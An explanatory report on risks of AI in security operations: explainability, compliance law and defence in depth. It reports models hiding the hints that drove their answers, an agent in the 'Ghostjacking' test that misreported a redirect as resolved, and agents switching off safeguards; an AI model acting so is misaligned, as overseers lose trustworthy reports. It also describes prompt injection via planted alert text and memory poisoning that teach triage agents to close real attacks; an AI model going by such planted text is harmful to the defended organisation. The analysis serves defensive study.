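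Removing the details is the more reliable defence. Alexopoulos and colleagues restored detection in every affected case by withholding the submitter's description, whereas Shahriar and colleagues found that instructing the model to ignore such context did not stop the attack. But a reviewer without the description may not understand what a change is for. An owner could leave the description out of the security check and show it only to a second reviewer, who judges whether the change does what it is meant to do.

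Fraudsters cannot easily change their nationality, but those in the less suspected group are still more likely to escape detection. Amsterdam's figures imply that the original model missed about 56% of the Dutch applicants who warranted investigation, compared with 41% of the non-Dutch ones. An organised group could exploit such a gap by recruiting people the model rarely flags and having them apply on its behalf.

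## Opacity: when a security decision cannot be explained

Amsterdam's welfare model used only 15 features, yet the journalists who audited it could not determine why its bias reversed. Huang lists this threat as "lack of explainability". It makes wrong decisions harder to find and correct, though it doesn't cause them.

People use "explainability" for four different things:

- an understanding of how a model works, such as which features a malware detector relies on
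- a reason for one decision
- a record of what the system read and did before it decided
- the ability to run the decision again and see whether the result is the same

A system can have some of these without the others. For example, an agent may log every search it makes but give no reason for its verdict. A vendor may understand its detector well but keep no copy of the files the detector classified.

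### Who needs what

Suppose a triage agent closes an alert about a 3 a.m. login by an intruder. An analyst reviewing the alert that night would have needed the agent's reason for closing it, backed by evidence that was quicker to check than the alert was to investigate. A general description of the model would not have helped, because it contains nothing about this login.

After a breach, an investigator needs a record of which logs the agent searched, what the searches returned, and which model and instructions it was running. The record can show whether the agent missed the evidence, never looked for it, or read text that the intruder had planted. To test whether planted text changed the verdict, the investigator can delete that text and run the decision again.

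Rerunning a decision is hard because vendors replace their models, and a web address that looked harmless that night may since have appeared on a blocklist. The owner therefore has to save the search results and settings and keep access to the same model. The investigator may also need many runs, because language models often choose words partly at random. If the agent closes the alert in 18 of 20 runs with the planted text and 3 of 20 without it, the text almost certainly affected the decision.

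An auditor has to judge thousands of decisions, and so needs complete records to sample from and enough understanding of the model to know where it is likely to fail. A person whose account the agent locked mainly wants a reason, and in some cases the law entitles them to one.

### Dividing the credit for one flagged file

Feature-attribution methods explain a detector's score by dividing it among the file's features. Suppose a detector scores a PDF at 0.9 and flags it, and the file contains JavaScript and an action that runs when someone opens the document. To work out each feature's share of the score, the vendor scores copies of the file with one or both features removed.

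| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Action only | 0.2 |
| JavaScript only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing the JavaScript lowers the score by 0.7, and removing the action lowers it by 0.4. These add up to 1.1, which is more than the 0.8 the two features contribute together. Adding only the JavaScript to the stripped file raises the score by 0.4, and adding only the action raises it by 0.1, for a total of just 0.5. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. JavaScript adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. The action's share is 0.25, and the two shares add up to 0.8. All three calculations describe the detector correctly, but they measure different things.

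With thousands of features, nobody can test every combination. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, switch off random sets of features and fit a simple formula to the resulting scores. They need only the detector's answers. Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of a neural network. It moves gradually from a blank input x′ to the real file x and tracks how the score f responds:

credit for feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path from x′ to x

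### How far the methods agree

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDFs and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. The methods differed considerably in which features they ranked highest, and on the source-code network every method chose a different top ten.

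Some methods also gave different explanations when rerun on the same inputs. When the researchers ran LIME, SHAP and a similar method called LEMNA three times, fewer than half of the top features stayed the same on average. For the network that took raw Android code as input, the overlap was 4% or less. Integrated gradients and the two other methods that use the network's internals gave identical results every time.

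A method can also give the same wrong answer every time, so the researchers removed each method's top features and measured how quickly the score fell. Integrated gradients did best overall and SHAP did worst. The test is imperfect because a file with features blanked out may be unlike anything the network trained on.

The sampling methods had particular trouble explaining why a file had passed. Removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, which leaves these methods with nothing to compare. On one Android detector, more than 65% of the apps got no useful explanation. An analyst investigating a missed attack would want to know why the file had passed.

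Later work has not settled the disagreement. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) reports that only 55% of the top features stayed the same across three runs when integrated gradients summarised many traffic records from one dataset. Explanations of single records were more stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The paper attributes the conflicts to the methods' different mathematical aims, as in the PDF example, rather than to noise.

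A list of features is therefore a lead for an analyst to check. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a paper on malware triage, warns against reading such lists as proof of cause. If a file's explanation keeps changing, the paper's proposed system routes the file differently from those with stable explanations.

### What defenders and attackers learn

Attributions can be more useful to developers than to analysts, because a pattern across thousands of files is more reliable than the attributions for a single file. Warnecke and colleagues found that the PDF detector relied mainly on JavaScript, which makes sense, but also on the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious link to whether the file is malicious. The source-code network gave weight to semicolons and brackets.

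Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, approximated Windows malware detectors with small decision trees and examined the features in the trees by hand. At least 85% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. They were mostly file metadata, fragments of text, or traces of packing, which compresses or encrypts a program. Malware authors often pack their programs, but so do legitimate developers. In one experiment every malicious file was packed and no harmless one was, so a detector could have succeeded by recognising packing alone, and its accuracy on similar files would not have revealed the problem.

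Attackers can use the same information. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker could try to evade the PDF detector by hiding the JavaScript. Severi and colleagues used attributions to choose their backdoor triggers, and Yang and colleagues used their map of decisive bytes to disguise malware.

An owner can reduce this risk by giving people only the explanations they need. For example, an analyst can be told that a PDF runs code when opened. Adding that its score would drop to 0.5 without that action would also show an attacker what to remove. Developers need the detail about the score, but most analysts don't. However, withholding details makes it harder for outside researchers to check a model, as they did when they found the bias in Cylance's.

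### Why a written reason may not be the cause

A language model can explain a verdict in plain English, which is easier to read than a list of features. But it produces the explanation as it produces all its text, by predicting what comes next. If it writes the verdict first, the explanation cannot have caused it. Even if it writes the reasoning first, it can still base the verdict on the alert alone.

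*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps. The steps must be enough to determine the answer and must include everything in the prompt that affected it. Changing them must also change the answer. Suppose the agent closes the 3 a.m. alert because of a claim in the username field that the security team approved the login, but gives as its reason that the login came from a company address. The address may well belong to the company, in which case an analyst who checks the stated reason will find it true and never learn about the username.

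Researchers test faithfulness by adding a misleading hint to a quiz question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three automated methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact rates depend on the method.

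A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares the "thinking" text that these models write first with the answer they show the user. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The figures come from a search for keywords such as "professor" and "source", which could count a passing mention as an acknowledgement and miss a paraphrase. A SOC that stores only its agent's final answers may therefore lose much of the evidence about why the agent gave them.

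None of these questions involved security work, so the rates for triage agents are unknown. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but far from perfect. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. An investigator has a strong clue if an agent's thinking text discusses a planted note at length, but the note may have decided the verdict even if the text never mentions it.

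### What analysts do with explanations

Analysts wanted clearer alerts before language models arrived. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied practitioners' views of false alarms and concluded that interpretable, meaningful alarms would help them make better decisions. Alerts often lack local context. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a SOC manager said that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. An explanation would have let anyone who knew about the backups dismiss the alert at once, although it would not have given the model that context.

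Human analysts also struggle to explain their verdicts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six real cases from their own SOC and about five minutes for each. The analysts made 60 of 72 decisions correctly (83%). They explained 57 of those correct decisions, but only 22 of the explanations (39%) gave the real cause. In one case, a firewall rule for developers had set off the alarm. Eleven analysts recognised the alarm as false, but only one could explain why.

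Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%, which makes the 83% less impressive. Nearly all the information that analysts said they lacked was available in the logs or the asset database. The three analysts who did best had compared several sources instead of relying on one. So an agent that gathers the evidence in one place could help even if its verdicts are no better than an analyst's.

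*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent in a university SOC. It searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report on each ticket, and its interface keeps every search and raw result. In the first four weeks, when the drafts described the results only in words, analysts used it on three tickets. The researchers then attached screenshots of the pages the agent had looked up. The agent's text-only model could not have invented these images. Over the next two months, analysts used the agent on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their reports.

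Across all 108 tickets, analysts kept some or all of the draft 91% of the time but agreed with the verdict only 67% of the time, so they were not just approving whatever the agent wrote. The study does not show that their decisions improved, because nobody independently checked the final verdicts. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent. A genuine screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but the lookup may be irrelevant. In one case the agent looked up a malicious program that the alert mentioned only as background, then reported it as if it were on the user's computer.

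In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make written reasons short enough to review. They had a language model write 10 to 15 steps explaining the correct label for each training alert. They then measured how sensitive the predicted label was to each step, and kept the three to five steps with the most influence for their length. Finally, they trained specialist models for four groups of alerts to write a similarly short list of steps before giving a verdict.

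On a test set from a collection of 100,000 alerts, the system, which writes short reasoning, gave the right risk level 94.2% of the time. A model that wrote long reasoning was right 90.1% of the time, and one that wrote none was right 85.3% of the time. The system took 2.31 seconds per alert, compared with 3.89 for the long-reasoning model. Without further training, the system's accuracy fell to 72.1% on network attacks from a different dataset.

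These results suggest that short reasons can improve accuracy, but they do not show that the system can be audited. No analyst or auditor tried to use the reasons. The models receive the full alert as well as their own list when they produce a verdict, so the list may omit what determined the verdict. The researchers also give the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another, and an auditor would need the right value to rerun a decision.

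Researchers do not yet know whether explanations improve security decisions or only increase trust. Many of the 25 practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted reasons and sources so they could verify a model's output. Others warned that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, which makes people more likely to accept it. Overall, the group rated over-reliance as the most serious risk. Thurner and colleagues did not run an experiment that varies the reasons analysts see, and they leave that to future research.

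Such an experiment would have to count missed attacks separately from other errors. Suppose an agent judges 100 alerts and gets ten wrong, each time calling an attack harmless. Analysts who see no reasons overrule seven of the wrong verdicts and ten of the right ones, so 87 final decisions are correct. Analysts who see persuasive reasons overrule three wrong verdicts and two right ones, so 91 are correct. Accuracy is higher with reasons, but missed attacks rise from three to seven.

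### Whether a simple model would do as well

One proposed answer to opacity is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules. Warnecke's PDF data allow a rough test of a single rule that flags every PDF containing JavaScript. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the harmless ones, so the rule would miss 12% of the malware. The neural network missed 0.2% and wrongly flagged about 0.9% of harmless files. Among a million PDFs, 100 of them malicious, the rule would raise about 60,000 false alarms and the network about 9,000. A scorecard with ten features might close much of that gap, but Warnecke and colleagues did not test one.

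Zhao and colleagues compared their system with boosted trees, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees. The trees got 82.1% of risk levels right, 12 points below the full system but only three points below the language model that wrote no reasons. The lower score is weak evidence against readable models, because hundreds of combined trees are also hard for a person to read.

A short model is also only as readable as its features. An analyst can easily read a rule about the randomness of the bytes in one part of a file but learn little from it. No short list of rules is enough to determine what an unfamiliar script does.

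Simple rules are most promising for decisions that recur. Elastic, for example, uses fixed queries to close obvious false alarms. In the university SOC, analysts closed 26 alerts as harmless after the agent had labelled them uncertain. Of those, 15 came from a single detection rule about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, which students there often use. A one-line exception would have closed all 15 for a reason anyone could read, but it would also have let through an intruder who used the same service.

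## Non-compliance: when the security system breaks the rules

A security AI system can break the law even when it works as its owner intended. Protecting a network usually means monitoring its users, and the law limits how far an organisation may do that. Huang attributes non-compliance to misconfiguration or improper training, which doesn't cover this case.

Suppose a European manufacturer uses an agent to catch phishing and stolen accounts. The agent reads employees' messages, sends logs containing their names to a language model that an outside company runs, and locks any account that an intruder seems to have taken over. One night it locks out a sales manager who is downloading a customer list for a trade fair. Reading the messages, sending the logs and locking the account could each breach the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, even though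 nobody attacked the agent.

### Reading employees' messages

An organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data. One basis is a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned do not override. Recital 49, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer can therefore monitor its network without employees' consent. Their consent would rarely count as freely given, because few people can refuse their employer.

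The company must still use only the data it needs. If employees exchange 24,000 messages a day and ordinary software finds that 2% contain an attachment or an unfamiliar link, the agent could read only those 480. It would then miss scams that use only persuasive text, such as a fake request from the chief executive to change a supplier's bank details. The company can have the agent read more messages if it can show that this risk justifies it. Some messages will also reveal illnesses or union membership, and a legitimate interest alone does not permit the use of such data.

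The GDPR also restricts new uses of data collected for another purpose. If someone gives the personnel department access to the agent's findings, and managers use them to see who is looking for another job, the company has probably broken this rule, even though the agent hasn't changed.

When monitoring is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must assess the impact before starting. For example, systematically monitoring employees' workstations and internet use probably requires an assessment, according to guidance from EU data protection authorities.

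### Sending logs to an outside model

The manufacturer needs a contract that allows the model's vendor to process the logs only on the manufacturer's instructions. If the vendor used the logs to train its own models, it would be processing them for its own purpose and would need its own legal basis. If the model runs outside the European Economic Area, the manufacturer also needs a legal mechanism for the transfer, such as standard contract terms that the European Commission has approved. One wrong setting can cause a breach, for example by sending the logs to a data centre on another continent.

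Replacing names with codes reduces the harm if the vendor leaks the logs, but the GDPR still applies to them. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under a ruling of the EU Court of Justice, coded data may not be personal data for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This does not help the manufacturer, because the data remain personal for the company that holds the key and for any vendor that processes them on its behalf.

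Codes also remove context the agent needs, though the company can restore some of it, for example by describing a user as a sales manager who normally works days. The company could avoid the transfer by running a model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did to analyse its break-in, but it would then have to maintain the model itself.

### Locking an account

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A 20-minute account lock that a colleague lifts after a phone call probably does not meet that test, but losing an account that someone needs to earn a living can. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had used automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement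 was little more than symbolic.

Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to comply. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

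By the same reasoning, an agent's verdict could itself count as the decision if analysts almost always follow it. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the court wanted to avoid a situation where neither owed the applicant an explanation. That problem doesn't arise here because the manufacturer both runs the agent and employs the analyst.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. The preamble mentions security and fraud prevention as purposes for which a law might authorise them. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their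 data. A regulator or court decides how much the company may withhold as a trade secret.

The manufacturer can meet most of these demands if the agent locks the account at once and an analyst with the power to unlock it reviews the evidence soon afterwards. A person should decide separately whether to discipline the sales manager.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk because of their intended purpose. Most security AI systems appear to fall outside that class.

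| Use | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malware on office laptops | Not high-risk | The Act does not list this use |
| Detecting bank-card fraud | Not high-risk | The entry on credit scoring exempts the detection of financial fraud |
| Choosing welfare applications to investigate for fraud | High-risk | Public benefits have their own entry, which has no fraud exception |
| Scoring employees as possible insider threats | High-risk | The Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour |
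| Protecting a water company's control systems | Disputable | The preamble excludes cybersecurity components, but a failure could endanger health |

The last row depends on what counts as a "safety component". Under *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a paragraph to Article 6 under which any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety does qualify. An agent that could wrongly isolate the computer controlling a water plant's pumps arguably meets that test, and a recital cannot override an article.

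The same regulation makes high-risk status less likely for security features in consumer devices. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported on an earlier Commission document that would have classed AI-based cybersecurity components of internet-connected devices as high-risk. The amended Act excludes from that category products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, which should exempt many of these devices.

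A security team is most likely to end up with a high-risk system by accident when it monitors staff. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists tools that monitor behaviour or affect dismissals among the Commission's examples. The manufacturer's agent looks for phishing, so it is probably not high-risk. That could change if the company had the agent rank employees by how often they fall for phishing and gave managers the list. Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement makes no difference to the classification under the draft guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators are likely to use them as a benchmark, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

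An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. It may also take on the duties of a "provider", normally the system's developer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can become a provider by building an agent for a high-risk purpose or using a general-purpose model for one. The company must then manage the system's risks, document its design, assess whether it complies and register it in an EU database.

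Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attack. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model (adversarial examples) and attacks on confidentiality. These correspond closely to poisoning, evasion and extraction in Huang's list of threats. However, the Act's definition of high risk includes software that sorts job applications but excludes most malware detectors, which face these attacks every day. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, covers antivirus software. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

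None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for the Act's listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors that constantly retrain their detectors will have to work out which changes count as significant.

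The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

Under a change already in force, owners may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check a system for bias if no other data would do. They must delete the data afterwards. This makes Amsterdam-style tests easier to justify, but the Act does not require them for systems outside the high-risk class.

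### When a closed alert delays a report

Organisations have to report serious incidents quickly, and an agent that wrongly closes an alert can use up the time they have to do so. Providers of important services such as energy and transport report under NIS2, an EU security directive. Banks instead report under DORA, the equivalent regulation for finance. Both must also report under the GDPR if a breach affects personal data and is likely to put people at risk.

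| Law | First report | Next report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the second report |
| DORA | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the second report |
| GDPR | 72 hours after becoming aware | Further details as they emerge | No fixed date |

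Suppose an agent at an energy company closes a real alert at 3 a.m. on Monday, and an analyst discovers the intrusion at 10 a.m. on Thursday. The company has already missed both the 24-hour and the 72-hour deadlines if it became aware on Monday, but neither if it became aware on Thursday.

Thursday is the more natural start for the deadline. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates EU regulators, interprets the GDPR to mean that a company is aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and an unexamined alert does not provide that certainty. The answer is less clear if the agent wrote on Monday that someone had probably stolen the account, then closed the alert for another reason. A regulator could argue that the agent's finding was certain enough to make the company aware on Monday. Even if the deadline runs from Thursday, the three-day delay could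 be evidence that the company's security was inadequate, which is a separate violation.

Under DORA, a bank that does not classify an incident as major within the first 24 hours has four hours to report it once it does. An agent that underrates incidents can therefore delay a report for days without the bank missing a formal deadline. Overrating incidents is also harmful, because staff who should be containing an attack may spend the first hours reporting or reclassifying a false alarm. In either case, a complete record of what the agent read and did helps show what the bank knew and when.

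The EU is considering looser GDPR rules on reporting data breaches. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, backed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The 72-hour deadline applies in the meantime.

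### Binding law and guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a company's duties depend on its industry, the type of data and the states where it operates. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, as it did over Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy law must follow new rules when automated technology replaces human judgement in significant decisions such as dismissals.

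NIST's Cyber AI Profile is guidance that applies the agency's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, its tables list considerations for each security outcome and give the outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each area. The part on defence stresses that people must oversee the AI for an organisation to stay within the law. NIST released the preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller draft for 2026.

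Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use the profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A company that ignored it would not break the law, but might find it harder to defend its choices after a breach.

A second set of voluntary practices deals with agents that exceed their instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that NIST and two other US agencies published the practices in October 2026. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. An agent that switched off a safeguard on its own initiative would fit the definition. If a prompt injection caused the agent to do so, the agencies would treat the action as instructed by the attacker.

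### When the system writes its own audit evidence

Some security AI systems check compliance instead of looking for intruders. They compare an organisation's settings with a standard and gather evidence for an auditor. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes tools that collect this evidence directly from a company's cloud services. Such a tool can check whether every account requires a second login step, whereas an employee might have sent a screenshot of only one account.

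Evidence written by a language model is less reliable than evidence that software copies from the source. A model can produce convincing minutes of a security review that never took place. An agent that runs a safeguard and also reports on it can do both incorrectly. In the Ghostjacking test, the agent redirected the company's web traffic to the attacker and reported the problem as resolved, so an auditor who read only that report would have recorded a success.

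The best-known recent dispute over automated evidence concerns Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold automated compliance. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's safeguards (SOC here does not mean security operations centre). In *Delve*, from early 2026, an anonymous group of former customers called DeepDelver accused the company of supplying fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and of effectively doing the auditors' work itself. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the group's claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

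Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard templates, according to Inc. The matter was still unresolved in May 2026. It is unclear how much AI was involved. DeepDelver alleges that customers who refused the ready-made evidence faced mostly manual work, with "little real automation or AI". If the allegations are true, the case shows the risk of letting one company both produce the evidence and shape the audit, whether or not a language model writes the text.

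Templates could explain identical descriptions more easily than identical results. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to be suspicious of a provider whose reports show no incidents at dozens or hundreds of organisations. If each of 494 companies independently had a 1% chance of a reportable incident during its audit period, the chance that none had one would be about 0.7%.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable. A customer can reduce this risk by keeping the raw evidence and choosing an auditor that the software provider does not control. The auditor can then repeat a sample of the checks directly. This uses some of the time that automation saved, but repeating 30 checks is still far less work than doing thousands by hand.

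NIST has drafted a guide to using AI to compare an organisation's security with the agency's framework. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that the draft presents its examples as aids to analysis, not as methods of assurance, and tells organisations to have qualified staff review the AI's output.

### Do these duties slow defenders down?

Defenders can argue that attackers don't have to write impact assessments. In MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop warn that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond. If the law required an analyst to approve every account lock, an intruder could use the delay to copy the company's files.

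Most of the duties do not delay the response to an attack, because the manufacturer writes its impact assessment and signs its contract with the vendor before the agent starts work. These tasks cost money and can delay deployment by months, which is hard on small companies. Article 22 probably leaves room for a short automatic lock. Incident reports do take up time during an attack, especially when several laws require different reports about the same event. The Commission and the Council have proposed simpler reporting channels.

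Data minimisation is harder to reconcile with security. If the manufacturer deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers an intrusion after 90, investigators cannot see how the intrusion began. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so the company could keep login records for a year and the contents of messages for a few days. Deleting messages also limits what an attacker who takes over the agent can steal.

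People under surveillance need protection from the defender as well as from intruders. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. The national courts had not established whether the employer had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be. An AI agent can now read every employee's messages for less than it once cost to read one person's, so such intrusion can affect a whole workforce.

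In *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues that reducing an organisation's duty to keep records can make it harder for workers to prove that the organisation broke the law. The sales manager would need such records to show why the agent had locked the account, and an investigator would need them after a break-in. Merging duplicate incident reports would save defenders time without removing that evidence.

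## Defence in depth and security as a vertical layer

Every safeguard fails against some attacks. Defence in depth means using several, so that an attack does not succeed just because one fails. The term comes from the military, where defenders hold several lines, one behind another, instead of committing all their forces to the first. Engineers in safety-critical industries such as nuclear power adopted the principle, and by the early 2000s the US National Security Agency was promoting it for computer networks.

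The military comparison is limited because an army loses soldiers and time at each line, whereas a malware author loses little when an attack fails and can revise the malware and try again. Defence in depth on a computer therefore depends more on each safeguard stopping attacks that the others miss than on wearing attackers down. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observed in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* that security experts commonly prescribe diverse detection systems but that empirical evidence of their effectiveness is rare.

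Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, recommends defending AI agents against prompt injection at six points, from filtering incoming text to monitoring what the agent does. He argues that an attack must defeat all six defences to succeed. However, the additional defences add little protection if they tend to fail on the same attacks.

### Depth and coverage

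Defence in depth means placing several safeguards in an attacker's path, whereas treating security as a vertical layer means that every part of a system needs security controls. A system can have several safeguards along one path and still have parts with no controls, or have controls in every part but only one safeguard on a given path.

Suppose a company scans each email attachment with three products but lets any employee edit the database where its triage agent stores memories. Malware in an attachment has to get past three safeguards, but there are none to stop someone from adding a false memory. This company has depth in one place and poor coverage. A second company puts a password on the database, a signature check on the agent's software and a filter on its agent's inputs. It has covered every part, but with only one control each, so an attacker who gets past that control faces no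 other on that part.

### Two versions of Layer 6

In his 2025 article, Huang describes Layer 6 as integrating security and compliance controls into all of an agent's operations, but the seven threats he then lists concern only AI systems that do security work.

The later MAESTRO playbook keeps the description but uses the layer to cover access control, identity and policy. An engineer who follows it checks whether one person holds too many permissions and which regulations apply. Huang himself moved closer to this version in 2026. His Layer 6 includes threats such as stolen credentials and "autonomy creep", in which a team gradually loosens an agent's limits without formally approving the change.

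The two versions could cause a misunderstanding. One team might test whether attackers can poison its detector, another might review administrators' permissions, and both would report that they had covered Layer 6. An organisation needs both checks, and they are connected because controlling who can write to the training data helps defend against poisoning.

The 2025 list overlaps heavily with other layers, especially Layer 5 (evaluation and monitoring) and Layer 1 (the foundation model).

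| Layer 6 threat | Closest threat in Layer 5 | Closest threat in Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | False data in the monitoring system | Poisoned training data |
| Evasion | Agents that avoid triggering alerts | Inputs made to fool the model |
| Compromise | Malicious code in monitoring tools | Backdoors in the model |
| Extraction | Leaks through logs and dashboards | Model theft through queries |

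Bias, lack of explainability and non-compliance have no direct equivalent in Layers 1 and 5. For the other four threats, an engineer who had worked through both layers would already have found most of the ways to attack a triage agent, which is both a model and a monitoring tool.

Layer 6 adds the consequence of fooling a detector, which is that everything behind it loses a safeguard. That matters to anyone counting safeguards, but it doesn't require a separate layer. A team could mark each component that serves as a safeguard, wherever it sits in the architecture, and work out what else would stop an attack if that component failed. This would also avoid listing the same threat twice under different owners.

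### One attack through several layers

Huang sketches an attack that crosses three layers. The attacker exploits a flaw in a container, the packaged environment in which an agent runs (Layer 4), and uses that access to plant data in the agent's store (Layer 2). The next update trains the model on the planted data (Layer 1).

Suppose the agent triages alerts. An intruder in the container adds 300 false case notes, all recording that large transfers from a certain server were backups. The agent consults the notes and starts closing alerts about that server. A month later the company fine-tunes the model on its case notes, and the model learns to close those alerts too. The monitoring dashboard (Layer 5) shows fewer open alerts, which looks like an improvement. The model still closes the alerts even if the company then repairs the container and deletes the notes.

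The company could have stopped this at several points. It could have let the container read old notes but required approval to add new ones. An analyst could have checked a sample of the notes before training, or the company could have tested the new model on a simulated theft from that server. A fixed rule could have escalated every large transfer to an unfamiliar address. But if one administrator's account controls the container, the notes, the training and the rules, an intruder who steals its password can defeat all four safeguards.

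### The arithmetic of a shared weakness

Take three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely, and all three miss

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of attacks

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.26% of the remaining attacks. Together the three miss

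5% + 95% × (5.26%)³ ≈ 5.01% of attacks

Because the safeguards' failures are correlated, about 501 of 10,000 attacks get through instead of 10. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal the correlation, because each one still misses 10% of attacks.

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would stop only about one of the 501, while one without it would stop about 250, even if it missed half of all attacks. A mediocre safeguard of a different kind can therefore add far more protection than another good one of the same kind.

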